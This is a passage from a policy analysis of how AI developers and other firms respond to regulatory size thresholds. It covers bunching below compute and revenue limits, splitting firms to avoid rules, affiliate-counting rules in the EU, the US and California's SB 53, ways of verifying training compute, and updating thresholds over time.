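With $C$ at $5 million and $v$ at $10 million, developers that wanted to use up to 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations would stop at the threshold instead. If a doubling is worth $50 million, only those that wanted less than 1.07 × 10²⁵ would stop there. If it is worth $5 million, the range extends to 2 × 10²⁵. Small developers with modest commercial prospects have the strongest reason to stop, since the EU's systemic-risk duties would apply to them in full if they crossed the threshold. The largest developers, whose models use around 10²⁷ operations, have no reason to cut back that far.

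In California, crossing 10²⁶ operations adds little burden for a developer with revenue below $500 million, but a developer with higher revenue takes on every duty in SB 53 at once. A developer decides whether to cross only once, since it remains a frontier developer afterwards. Gourio and Roys found that the threshold they studied mattered much less to firms that had already crossed it, and the same should be true of AI developers.

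The method economists used on French firms and American pig farms would show whether training runs cluster below either threshold. A researcher would list models with their training compute and release dates, count them in narrow bands, each perhaps 25% wide, and use the bands far from 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ to estimate how many models to expect near those figures. An excess just below a threshold and a gap just above it would suggest avoidance, especially if the pattern appeared only for models planned after the threshold became law. The researcher would also check a figure that no law mentions, such as 3 × 10²⁵, in case developers just prefer round numbers.

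The test would be much weaker than the French one. Gourio and Roys had thousands of firms at each size, whereas very few models have used close to 10²⁶ operations. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so researchers must rely on outside estimates. When Garicano and colleagues simulated errors in measuring firm size, a typical error of a factor of about 1.6 made the bulge below 50 employees almost impossible to see. Estimates of training compute could easily be that far off. Developers' own figures would be more precise, but a developer near the threshold can choose whether to count the compute used for failed runs or for generating training data, much as French employers chose what to declare.

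For AI labs, the effect of avoidance also depends on which threshold they avoid. A lab that turns away customers to keep its revenue under $500 million still has the same model, so it is no safer. A lab that trains with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 1.2 × 10²⁶ builds a slightly weaker model. If danger really rises at the compute threshold, that is partly what lawmakers wanted. Otherwise, the lab has escaped safety work on a model nearly as capable as the one it planned.

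### Grace periods

Throughout the period of these studies, France had a grace period that delayed the new duties after a firm crossed the threshold. A firm had to exceed 50 employees for at least 12 months in the previous three years, and then had another year to comply. The spike in declared headcounts appeared despite this delay. In 2019, partly in response to the high estimates of the cost, the French government relaxed the way the thresholds apply.

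Short delays save little money for a firm that expects to stay the same size. At an interest rate of 10%, delaying a permanent yearly cost by one year reduces its present value by about 9%. In the example with a 20% margin, a one-year delay lowers the top of the range only from $525 million to about $523 million, and a five-year delay lowers it to about $515 million.

Fast-growing firms gain more from a delay because they can pay the same bill out of a much larger income, but a long delay is also most dangerous when it is given to them. A lab that doubles its revenue every year would have $16 billion in sales five years after crossing $500 million, and with a five-year grace period it would not yet need a safety framework. SB 53 already gives every lab a short delay because it applies the threshold to the previous year's revenue. Requiring two years above the threshold, as the EU does before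 a firm loses SME status, would mainly protect labs whose revenue fluctuates around it.

### Duties that rise gradually

Lawmakers can also remove the jump in cost. If the cost of the duties rose steadily from nothing at $500 million in revenue to $5 million at $1 billion, each extra dollar of sales would add 1 cent of compliance cost. A lab that makes 20 cents on that dollar would still keep 19, so the duties would give it no reason to stop growing. More generally, if a total cost $C$ rises evenly over a range of revenue $W$, firms have no reason to stop growing as long as $C/W$ is less than their profit margin $m$. With a $5 million cost and a 20% margin, any range wider than $25 million is enough.

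New York and Illinois both charge large developers fees, and either state could easily make its fee grow with revenue. Safety work is harder to divide, because a lab can't usefully write part of a framework. But legislators could introduce the duties in steps, for example by requiring the framework at $500 million in revenue, outside evaluators at $750 million and a yearly audit at $1 billion.

Starting the three duties at separate thresholds can reduce the sales lost without reducing the number of labs that hold back. If the duties cost $1.5 million, $1.5 million and $2 million, the ranges of sales in which a lab would hold back are $7.5 million, $7.5 million and $10 million wide. Together they are as wide as the single range they replace, so if labs are spread evenly, just as many hold back. But labs give up fewer sales on average, and the total sales lost fall by about two thirds.

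Regulators' discretion can also weaken the incentive to stay below a compute threshold. The European Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ operations, so a developer that stops just short of that figure can't be certain of escaping the duties. If it expects a 50% chance of designation, stopping saves it half as much on average. In the example where doubling compute is worth $10 million, the largest run worth cutting short falls from 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations to about 1.2 × 10²⁵.

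## Whether firms split to avoid the rules

A company can get below a size threshold without losing sales by splitting in two. A lab with $800 million in revenue could get down to a $500 million threshold by turning customers away, but it would lose $300 million in sales. If it instead moved half its business into a second company with the same owners, the two companies together would still sell $800 million of services. Because owners lose little by splitting, many laws add connected companies together when measuring their size. How well this prevents splitting depends on which connections the law counts.

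### Japan's value-added tax

The best-known study of splitting is about the 3% value-added tax that Japan introduced in April 1989. A business normally collects the tax from its customers, subtracts the tax it paid to its suppliers and pays the government the difference. To simplify this calculation for small businesses, the government let most businesses with sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) assume that their purchases came to 80% of sales.

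A company with sales of 500 million yen and purchases of only 65% of that would have collected 15 million yen in tax and paid 9.75 million of tax to its suppliers, so it would normally have owed 5.25 million. Under the simplified scheme it would have owed 3 million and kept the other 2.25 million, about $15,000. A company with twice the sales got no such benefit, but by splitting into two companies it could get the benefit twice.

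Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the tax and found that they had clustered just below the limit. The sample, described in a 2006 draft of the paper, was about 15,000 companies a year in groups with a listed parent. Between 1988 and 1990, the share with sales of 400 to 500 million yen rose from 3.5% to 3.8%, after adjustment for changes in industry, age and other traits. The share with sales between 500 million and 1 billion yen, the companies that could get under the limit by splitting in two, fell from 13.1% to 12.4%. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when the limit was no longer 500 million yen, showed no such shift.

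Companies that held back sales would also cluster below the limit, so in the draft Onji examined 7,619 subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998. Of those founded before the tax, 46% had sales below 500 million yen a few years after they were founded. The share rose to 53% for those founded under the original tax rules, then fell to 49% and 44% as the government cut the benefit in two steps. Onji estimated that the tax accounted for 10.7% to 12.7% of the group companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991. The abstract of the 2009 article reports the clustering but not this estimate.

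One trucking group shows how little a split could involve. While the tax bill was going through parliament, the group founded a company with the same head, telephone number and address as one of its subsidiaries. Together the two had sales of 529 million yen, just over the limit. Many other groups also moved their transport work into separate companies, probably because this work was easy to separate from the rest of the business.

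Japan had only a loose rule against such splits. The tax office counted a new company together with its parent only if the parent had founded it by handing over assets instead of cash and related parties closely held its shares. Even then, the office treated a new company in a different industry separately in later years.

Splitting cost the Japanese government about 22 billion yen in 1990, roughly 0.5% of the tax's revenue. Onji treats that figure as an upper limit on the waste, since a company would not split if the less efficient structure cost it more than it saved in tax.

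### Evidence from other countries

Massenz (2025), in *Tax-Motivated Firm Splitting*, objects that Onji's article does not test splitting directly, because companies could have got under the limit in other ways. Massenz studied owner-managed firms in the Netherlands, where from 2009 the profits tax was 20% up to €200,000 and about 25% above it. An owner with €400,000 in profit could save up to €11,000 a year by splitting it between two companies. The study compared firms that had profits of €175,000 to €300,000 before the change with firms that had somewhat lower profits.

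Among the firms with more to gain, the number of companies per owner rose by about 0.6% from 2012, when the Netherlands abolished its €18,000 minimum capital for a new company. The effect is small, but Massenz thinks it is an underestimate because the data leave out owners who do not work in their companies. The firms also became less likely to file a joint tax return with their sister companies. Their total assets, staff and range of industries did not change, so the owners had rearranged their companies only on paper.

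Researchers who look for bunching can also miss splitting. If the limit is 100, a company with sales of 150 that divides in half becomes two companies with sales of 75 each, well below the limit. In *Beyond the Notch* (2026), Kuchumova, Ozhegova and Zorina found this pattern in Russia. When the government raised the revenue limit of a simplified tax scheme, the change revealed an excess of firms far below the old limit.

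In South Korea, employers with fewer than five workers are exempt from parts of labour law, including extra pay for night shifts. Asia Business Daily's *I Only Saw the Boss's Daughter Once* reports that the labour ministry suspected 144,561 workplaces of posing as businesses of that size in 2024, up from 37,994 in 2015. The count overstates splitting because it also includes employers that disguise staff as freelancers. In one disputed case, a café worker said about 13 people worked under one owner, whose family had registered eight businesses in three names. Her pay came first from him and then from his wife. The owner denied splitting and called it a family business.

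### How the EU adds up connected companies

The EU's definition of an SME includes rules for counting connected companies. A company is independent if no other company holds 25% or more of its capital or votes, and it holds no such stake itself. Two companies are usually "partner enterprises" if one holds 25% to 50% of the other, and a company must add that percentage of its partner's staff, turnover and assets to its own. They are "linked enterprises" if one holds more than 50% of the other's votes, can appoint most of its board, or can dominate it under a contract. A company must add all of a linked enterprise's figures to its own.

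Suppose a firm has 180 staff, €30 million in turnover and €20 million in assets. An investor company with 400 staff, €100 million in turnover and €90 million in assets buys a stake in it.

| Investor's stake | Staff counted | Turnover counted | Assets counted | SME? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | €30m | €20m | yes |
| 30% | 300 | €60m | €47m | no |
| 60% | 580 | €130m | €110m | no |

If the investor also owns all of a company with 200 staff, those 200 are first added to the investor's own staff. If the investor holds 30% of the firm, the firm would then add 30% of the combined 600 to its own staff, for a total of 360.

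Venture capital companies, universities and some other investors can hold up to 50% of a firm without becoming its partners, as long as they do not control it. A start-up that is 40% owned by a venture fund can therefore remain an SME, while one that is 40% owned by a chip maker must add 40% of the chip maker's staff and finances to its own.

The EU also counts two companies as linked if the same person, or a group of people acting together, controls both and they operate in the same market or in neighbouring ones. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule in 2014, in a case about HaTeFo, a German company that wanted the higher investment subsidy reserved for SMEs. The court held that two companies can be linked even without any of the formal ties on the EU's list, if the people behind them work together closely enough to make them a single economic unit. Those people do not need to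 have a contract with each other, and the authorities do not need to prove that they meant to get around the SME definition. Under that judgment, the Japanese trucking group's two companies would probably have counted as linked.

### The American test of control

The SBA treats companies as affiliates if one has the power to control the other, or if a third party has the power to control both, whether or not anyone uses that power. It then counts all of an affiliate's receipts or employees, rather than a share of them, toward a company's size.

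The SBA treats an owner as controlling a company if they hold at least half of its voting shares, or a smaller block that is large compared with everyone else's. A 30% owner may therefore control a company whose other shares are spread among hundreds of people. The SBA also considers shared managers, family ties and contracts. It presumes that a firm depends on any company that provides 70% or more of its receipts over three years, but the firm can rebut this.

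Another SBA rule covers spin-outs. The SBA may treat two companies as affiliates if former managers or key employees of one start and run the other in a related industry, and the older company supplies the new one with contracts, money, facilities or technical help. The founders can avoid this by showing a clean break between the companies. Without such a rule, a company could send a few trusted managers to set up a supposedly independent small business.

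### Forbidding the split itself

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, deals with splitting more directly. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", with extra duties, if it meets certain thresholds. These include a size threshold of €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, and a user threshold of 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for a single service. The Act measures size across the whole group, so dividing the company doesn't bring it under the size threshold. But a group could divide a messaging service with 60 million users into two apps with 30 million each, which would put both below the user threshold.

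Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a company from dividing its services, by contract, by technical means or in any other way, in order to get below the thresholds. If a company does so, the Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper.

A ban that depends on purpose has a weakness because a company can nearly always give another reason for a split. Russia's rules on business splitting have a similar problem. According to the consulting firm B1, they depend on whether the same people control the businesses and whether they intended to cut tax artificially, which leaves room for subjective judgments. Russia has also tried an amnesty. Pepeliaev Group's *Every silver lining has a cloud* (2025) explains that, from January 2025, firms that voluntarily stopped splitting could avoid back taxes and fines for 2022 to 2024 if they met certain conditions.

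### Investors and joint ventures in AI

SB 53 does not ban splitting, but it counts the revenue of affiliates. The California Legislature defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. If the $800 million lab divides into two companies with one owner, each still counts as having $800 million in revenue, so the split does not help it avoid the rules. Unlike the EU, California combines the companies' revenue even if they are in unrelated markets.

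The law does not define control or set an ownership percentage for it. Its wording closely follows federal securities regulations, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, a contract or otherwise. A California court might adopt that meaning. If so, a minority investor's revenue would count only if the investor could direct the lab.

The same stake can therefore have very different effects under the three sets of rules. The table shows what share of a large company's size a lab must count when the company buys part of the lab.

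| Stake | EU rules for SMEs | SBA rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, other holdings tiny | none | all, if the block gives control | all, if the investor has control |
| 30%, one other owner with 70% | 30% | usually none | probably none |
| 50%, joint venture with another company | 50% | all | unclear |
| 60% | all | all | all |

Suppose a lab earns $300 million a year and a technology company with $100 billion in revenue owns 30% of it. The EU's method would add 30% of the investor's revenue to the lab's, for a total of $30.3 billion, far above the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53. Under SB 53, probably only the lab's own $300 million counts, unless its agreements with the investor amount to control. This is a large gap in the law if the aim is to identify labs that can afford safety work, since a rich minority investor often pays for the training, but a much smaller one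 if the aim is to hold the investor responsible only for what it can control.

It is harder to tell who controls a joint venture. If two companies each own half of a lab and each can block the other's decisions, a court could decide that both control it or that neither does. If both do, the lab must count their revenue along with its own. Otherwise it counts only its own.

If the same three people each own a third of two labs, no single person controls either lab, so whether the labs are under common control depends on whether a court treats the three as one group. The HaTeFo judgment settled this question for the EU's SME rules, but California has no equivalent ruling on SB 53.

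New York uses the same affiliate and revenue test, so it leaves the same questions open, but it may be able to answer them sooner. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, which it could perhaps use to explain what control means. Under the January 2026 bill that Gluck analysed, a privately held large developer must also give the department a list of everyone who has held at least 5% of it or its parent in the past five years, and update the list when ownership changes. These records could show that two labs share owners. But only large developers have to file, so if a large lab split into two small ones, neither would have to.

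### Former staff and cloud partners

Under California law, a new lab founded by people who left an older one is not an affiliate of the older lab unless one controls the other or someone controls both. The new lab's founders may have trained several models above 10²⁶ operations at their old employer, but those runs do not count toward the new lab. The law describes a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, and that person was the old company. The new lab becomes a frontier developer only when it starts a large enough training run of its own.

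This is reasonable if the founders really have left. If the old company gives them chips, money and a copy of its model, the SBA's rule on spin-outs might treat the two companies as affiliates, but SB 53 would do so only if the help amounted to control. Unless the handover was mainly for development or evaluation, the old company would still have to publish a transparency report, because giving a third party a model to use, modify or copy counts as deploying it.

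Many labs get their computing power from a cloud company that is also an investor. SB 53 counts the compute that a person "has used" to train a model. On the natural reading, the lab uses the chips even though the cloud company owns them, so renting them out does not make the cloud company a frontier developer.

The lab's revenue depends on the form of the deal. If the cloud company gives it $400 million of computing time in return for shares, that is an investment, not revenue. If it gives the same computing time as payment for using the lab's models, accountants would normally record it as revenue at its market value. A lab with $200 million in other sales would then have $600 million in revenue and fall into the heavier tier. SB 53 does not define gross revenue, so the lab's lawyers could dispute whether the computing time counts.

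A large company can also pay an exempt lab to train a model for it. *More on SB 53* mentions this as a general problem with size thresholds, which favour large buyers that outsource regulated work to small suppliers. The EU's AI Act covers a company that has someone else develop a model and then sells it under its own name. California's phrase "initiated the training" might cover a customer that orders a training run, but the customer would also have to be the one that used the compute. A large enough order would at least change the supplier's status, because the fees count towards the $500 million revenue threshold.

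### Training someone else's model further

Companies often take another developer's model and train it further for their own purposes. *More on SB 53* argues that they take on no duties under the California law, because it covers only a person who has personally used more than 10²⁶ operations. A reader disputes this in a comment on the post, pointing out that the law counts both "the original training run" and any later changes toward a model's total. On that reading, a company that slightly fine-tunes a very large model would also have trained a frontier model.

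The first reading fits the wording better, since the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used". It is also more practical, because under the other reading every small firm that fine-tunes a large open-weight model could count as a frontier developer.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out how much that was, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that poses systemic risk. A recital in the AI Act limits a modifier's duties to what it changed.

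In the table, company A trains a model and company B, which has no connection with A, trains it further. Both offer their versions in California and the EU.

| A's compute | B's added compute | California, counting each person's own compute | California, counting the model's total | EU: who is a provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | A | A and B | A |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | neither | B | A and B |
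| 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | A and B | A and B | A and B |

In the middle row, the finished model took 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold, but neither company used enough to cross it alone. This gap would matter more if A and B were sister companies. SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer does not add up their compute. A court could close the gap by treating the group as one developer, since courts must interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes. Legislators could close it more reliably by extending the affiliate rule to compute.

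A is also in an awkward position when B changes A's model. *More on SB 53* raised the concern, while the bill was pending, that A might have to publish a new transparency report for changes it knew nothing about. The enacted law does not expressly rule this out, but it requires the report when a developer deploys a model, which suggests that A need not report on B's releases. New York's governor addressed part of the problem when she signed the RAISE Act. Her memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), said that a developer reporting an incident with a model changed by an unaffiliated company may describe the limits of its knowledge.

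### Whether a split would pay

Firms in Japan could split easily because the same people kept running all the parts. California counts affiliates' revenue together, so a lab that wants to get under $500 million by splitting has to give up control of part of its business.

Suppose the lab with $800 million in revenue splits into two companies with different owners and $400 million each, saving the $5 million a year assumed earlier for the heavier duties. If the disruption reduces their combined sales by 5%, and they make 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, they lose $8 million a year in profit, which is more than the split saves even before legal fees.

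After a split, only one of the companies can keep the original chips and research team intact. The other could train its own model, but a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $56 million in chip rental at the prices assumed earlier, which equals eleven years of the compliance savings. It could also license the first company's model, but would then depend on a company it no longer controls. Researchers may leave during the reorganisation, and a second set of staff with access to the weights gives thieves another way to steal them.

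A large company that owns a small lab has an easier way to avoid the stricter rules. It can give its shares in the lab to its own shareholders, which makes the lab independent and lets it keep its team and model. If no one then controls both companies, the parent's revenue no longer counts, and a lab without sales moves to the lighter tier at the end of the year. A company with $30 billion in sales has little reason to do this just to save $5 million, but companies also separate from their labs for other reasons, such as raising money, and the lab's safety duties would shrink as a side effect.

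The incentive to split could become much stronger under SB 27, the bill to limit how much compute very large developers may use for research. A lab that spends $1.8 billion a year on frontier research could gain a lot by splitting into two that spend $900 million each, if the law measured them separately. A weak affiliate rule therefore does more harm as the duties get heavier, and a rule that is good enough for a law about publishing documents may be far too loose for one that caps research compute.

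No AI developer is widely known to have split to escape a safety law. Researchers have left OpenAI to found new labs, including Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever's SSI, but both companies existed before SB 53 passed. The lack of known cases is weak evidence so far that developers won't split, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the New York and Illinois laws start a year later. A private company may also split without leaving much public trace.

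Better ownership records would help to show whether firms split to avoid the rules. If every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold, had to name its main owners, its chip suppliers and any company from which it had received a model, a regulator could see whether new small labs were really parts of old large ones. It could look for labs that had recently been one company and still shared founders, chips or weights, and check whether they separated before or after they could expect a threshold to affect them. There are few enough labs to examine each case, which Onji could not do with 15,000 corporations. Regulators or courts would also have to decide when a minority investor or a group of founders has control, and whether sister companies must add up their compute.

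## Whether the line can be checked and kept up to date

California has no list of frontier developers. Each company adds up the computing operations used to train its model, checks its revenue for the previous year and decides for itself whether SB 53 applies. New York and Illinois will keep registers, but only of developers that have already classified themselves as large. The thresholds therefore depend on companies counting honestly, unless someone outside the company can also do the count.

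### Timing, measurement and outside checks

Bommasani and colleagues suggest three questions about any quantity that a law might use: when it becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Timing matters because developers can prepare if they know early that a law will cover them, and because some duties have to start early. For example, a developer can't choose its training data more carefully after a successful launch has taken it past a threshold based on user numbers.

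SB 53's revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a lab knows roughly by January which tier it will be in until December. Accounting rules for measuring sales are settled, though a lab near $500 million still has some room for choice. If customers pay $600 million for a lab's models through a cloud company that keeps a fifth, the lab's revenue is either $600 million or $480 million, depending on which company counts as the seller. SB 53 does not define gross revenue.

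Outsiders can check a listed company's revenue in its audited accounts. A private lab can keep its accounts confidential, so a journalist or a rival can't look up its revenue, although its investors and the tax authorities know it.

Every employer has payroll records, so a firm's headcount can be checked for any day of the year, but someone has to do the checking. Researchers who went through French payroll data found that many firms that declared 49 workers had more.

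Training compute also has the advantage that developers can estimate it in advance. Bommasani and colleagues think fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, despite disputes over how to count failed runs and data generated by other models. It is harder for outsiders to check, because they need access to the computers.

| Measure | When the developer knows it | Main dispute | Who else has a record |
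|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | when the year's books close | sales through partners | auditors, tax authorities, and the public if the firm is listed |
| Headcount | at any time | contractors and part-time staff | payroll and tax authorities |
| Training compute | roughly before training, exactly afterwards | failed runs, generated data | the cloud company, if the lab rents its chips |
| Spending on AI research | when the period ends | which work counts as AI | auditors, chip suppliers |

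### What happened with New York City's hiring law

New York City requires employers that use certain software to screen job candidates to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own software does. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 study of compliance by Wright and others as a warning that a law can fail through "widespread null compliance" when companies alone decide whether it covers them.

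An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, doesn't use such software, or has concluded that its recruiters still make the real decisions. Nobody can measure the rate of compliance without knowing how many firms the law covers.

A missing report under SB 53 is just as ambiguous. The developer may have stayed below 10²⁶ operations, released nothing, or ignored the law. A developer below the revenue threshold does not risk a fine for failing to report. The EU has the same gap, because it asks providers to notify the Commission when they reach 10²⁵ operations, and a company that believes it stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ will not do so.

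California's problem is easier to fix than New York City's, because few companies can pay for a training run near the threshold. The state could require anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations to file a one-line report of the total, whether or not they think the rest of the law applies to them. The regulator would then have a list of companies near the threshold to look into. Filing would cost a small lab almost nothing, since it has to know the total anyway.

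### Who else could count the operations

Regulators cannot yet check such a figure independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's rules, a 2023 US executive order (revoked in 2025), and the UK's voluntary approach. All three relied on figures from developers, and none set up a technical way to confirm them.

Cloud companies already have much of what a regulator would need. For billing, they record which chips a customer used, for how many hours and with what network connections. Ansari rates this source as usable now. A bill can't show exactly how many operations a model took, but it does set an upper limit. If a lab rented $h$ chip-hours on chips that can do at most $s$ operations per second, its training compute $C$ satisfies

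$$C \le 3600\, h\, s.$$

A lab that rented 10 million hours on chips with a top speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second can't have used more than 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below California's threshold of 10²⁶, so the regulator needs no further evidence. With 20 million hours, the maximum is 1.44 × 10²⁶. Chips rarely run at full speed, so this lab may well be below the threshold too, but the regulator would have to ask for its training logs to check.

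The method fails if the lab owns its chips or spreads the work over several cloud companies. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that would help a little. Each cloud company would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But if three companies each host a third of a training run, the customer's usage may stay below the warning level at all three unless they share their records.

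Software can also guess from a computer's behaviour whether it is training an AI model. In one set of tests it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who tries to disguise the work.

Electricity use is harder to hide. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt, including cooling, a run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days uses about 278,000 kWh a day, nearly 80 times as much. A regulator could notice that, but a large climate simulation can use a similar amount.

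The most direct check would be a counter in the chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's basic software may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. On that timeline, they would come too late to help with any threshold now in force.

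Even very strict bills delay verification. SB 27, which would limit the compute that the largest developers use for research, would not require independent verification of their reports until October 2028, 18 months after the limit begins. Until then, Lifland and colleagues note, the regulator would have no power to audit. Each developer could also choose how to measure its operations.

The choice between advertised and sustained speed could determine whether a developer exceeds a limit. Suppose a developer has two groups of chips with the same total advertised speed, but one sustains 70% of it and the other 30%. If the developer does all its research on the slower group and all its other work on the faster one, research makes up 50% of its computing power by advertised speed and 30% by sustained speed. The developer would exceed a 40% limit on research only if advertised speed were used.

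### Limits in money

Even a figure that everyone can check becomes outdated. The EU set its SME ceilings of €50 million in turnover and €43 million in assets in 2003 and has not changed them since. If prices had risen 2% a year, the European Central Bank's target, €50 million today would be worth about €32 million in 2003 euros.

Suppose a manufacturer had 200 staff, €35 million in turnover and €28 million in assets in 2003, and has since grown only in line with those prices. Its turnover is now €55 million and its assets are €44 million, so it has lost its SME status without hiring anyone or making more goods. Rising prices do not erode the headcount limit of 250, so the two financial limits have become stricter relative to it. The small mid-cap tier that the Commission added in 2025 softens the effect for such a firm but did not change the old ceilings.

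The UK and India have instead raised their limits in large steps. Between increases, inflation slowly brings more firms under the heavier rules. It does the same in the United States, where Bommasani and colleagues say record-keeping duties under federal wage law begin at $500,000 in sales. At 3% inflation, a fixed limit loses half its real value in about 23 years.

Inflation gradually tightens California's $500 million revenue test, but the problem is minor. Even at 3% a year, the figure would need to rise only to $580 million after five years, and a fast-growing lab can pass through that range in weeks. A threshold for spending on AI can loosen over time, because chips get cheaper. At the rental prices assumed earlier, $100 million pays for about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If those prices halved every two years, the same sum would pay for four times as many after four years, so a developer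 just under a $100 million threshold could train a much larger model than it can now.

### How many models will cross a fixed compute threshold

Compute thresholds become outdated much faster than money limits. Ansari estimates that the training compute of leading systems doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, the compute used to train the largest models grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold every 20 months.

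*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models would exceed the two best-known thresholds. It estimates the total computing power that will be available for AI and the share that will go to training, then divides that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. If the method is right, each range below has a 90% chance of containing the true number.

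| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 45 to 148 |

The ranges are wide, but even the lowest figure, 45, is a lot of models for a law meant to cover the frontier. The estimates are based on how developers divided their compute before 2024, when they used very little of it for reinforcement learning and other work after the first training run. If developers now put more compute into each model, the same total would produce fewer models, and a larger share of them would be above 10²⁶.

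The number of models above a threshold is a poor measure of whether the threshold is wrong, though. If 300 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law would cover far too many if most of them were harmless, but if most could help someone make a pathogen, that would justify a bigger regulator. A law about danger may also need to lower its threshold even as the leading models grow, because a given ability needs less compute every year.

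The gap between the two aims widens quickly. The table starts from 10²⁶ operations and assumes that the largest models grow fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Years from now | Threshold that keeps its distance from the largest models | Threshold that keeps covering the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
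| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

People who agree on every fact about AI progress can disagree about whether to raise or lower a compute threshold, depending on whether they mainly want to spare companies behind the leaders or to catch dangerous models. Small-business law has no real counterpart to this disagreement. When prices rise, everyone agrees that an SME ceiling has to rise too, even if they argue about how far. Ansari reports that Erben and others recommend raising the EU's compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A new California bill would lower the state's threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵.

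### Ways to update a threshold

The simplest method is to write the adjustment into the law. Anthropic's proposed revenue threshold, for example, rises with inflation without an annual vote. A legislature could do the same with compute by raising the threshold fourfold every year, but that could be much too fast if growth slowed. If the largest models grew only twofold a year from today's 10²⁷ operations, they would reach 8 × 10²⁷ after three years. The threshold would have risen from 10²⁶ to 6.4 × 10²⁷ by then, so the law would cover almost no developers.

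A threshold set relative to the largest model avoids that problem, much as tying an SME limit to national income avoids a single ceiling for rich and poor countries. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also forecasts that the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest will stay at about 15 a year, and the number within a factor of about three at about 7. A steady count would be much easier for a regulator with a fixed staff to plan for.

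But a relative threshold does badly on the three practical questions. Suppose the law covers models within a factor of ten of the largest, which today means 10²⁶ training operations or more. A lab planning a model at 2 × 10²⁶ expects to be covered. If a rival then releases a model trained with 3 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 3 × 10²⁶, and the lab's duties disappear although its model is no safer. The lab can't predict this, and may not be able to confirm it if the rival keeps its compute secret. An official could make the rule more predictable by announcing a new threshold once a year, but someone would still have to check the leading developer's compute.

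Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new act of Parliament, but Ansari notes that the Act has no formula that would force it to. The Commission can therefore use its judgement about what models can do, but it can also leave the figure unchanged for years.

California considered letting the attorney general revise SB 53's definition of a covered developer, but amendments in September 2025 removed that power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The legislature instead receives advice once a year.

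### California's yearly review

By 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department took public comments until June 2026.

SB 53 requires the department to favour definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. These preferences closely match the three questions in the report by Bommasani and colleagues, published while the bill was before the legislature. The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes.

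The instructions also call for the frontier definitions to cover models and developers "at the frontier", and for the definition of a large frontier developer to cover "well-resourced" ones. Read literally, the first aim is a reason to raise the compute threshold, since models trained with 10²⁶ operations are now about a tenth the size of the leading models. The second aim fits poorly with the revenue test. Safe Superintelligence, with its $7 billion and no sales, is well resourced by any ordinary standard but would not count as a large frontier developer. The department could recommend a spending test for that reason alone.

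The legislature has to pass a bill before any recommended change can take effect, and most new California laws take effect the following January. A change proposed at the end of 2026 would normally apply from January 2028, about 28 months after the legislature settled on the 10²⁶ threshold. If the compute used to train leading models doubles every six months, it will grow about 25-fold in that time. The Reason Foundation, which likes SB 53 for its narrowness, thinks the law's value depends on whether California keeps its definition of the frontier current.

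### AB 1

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, did not wait for the department before introducing AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the bill would rewrite SB 53 and lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations.

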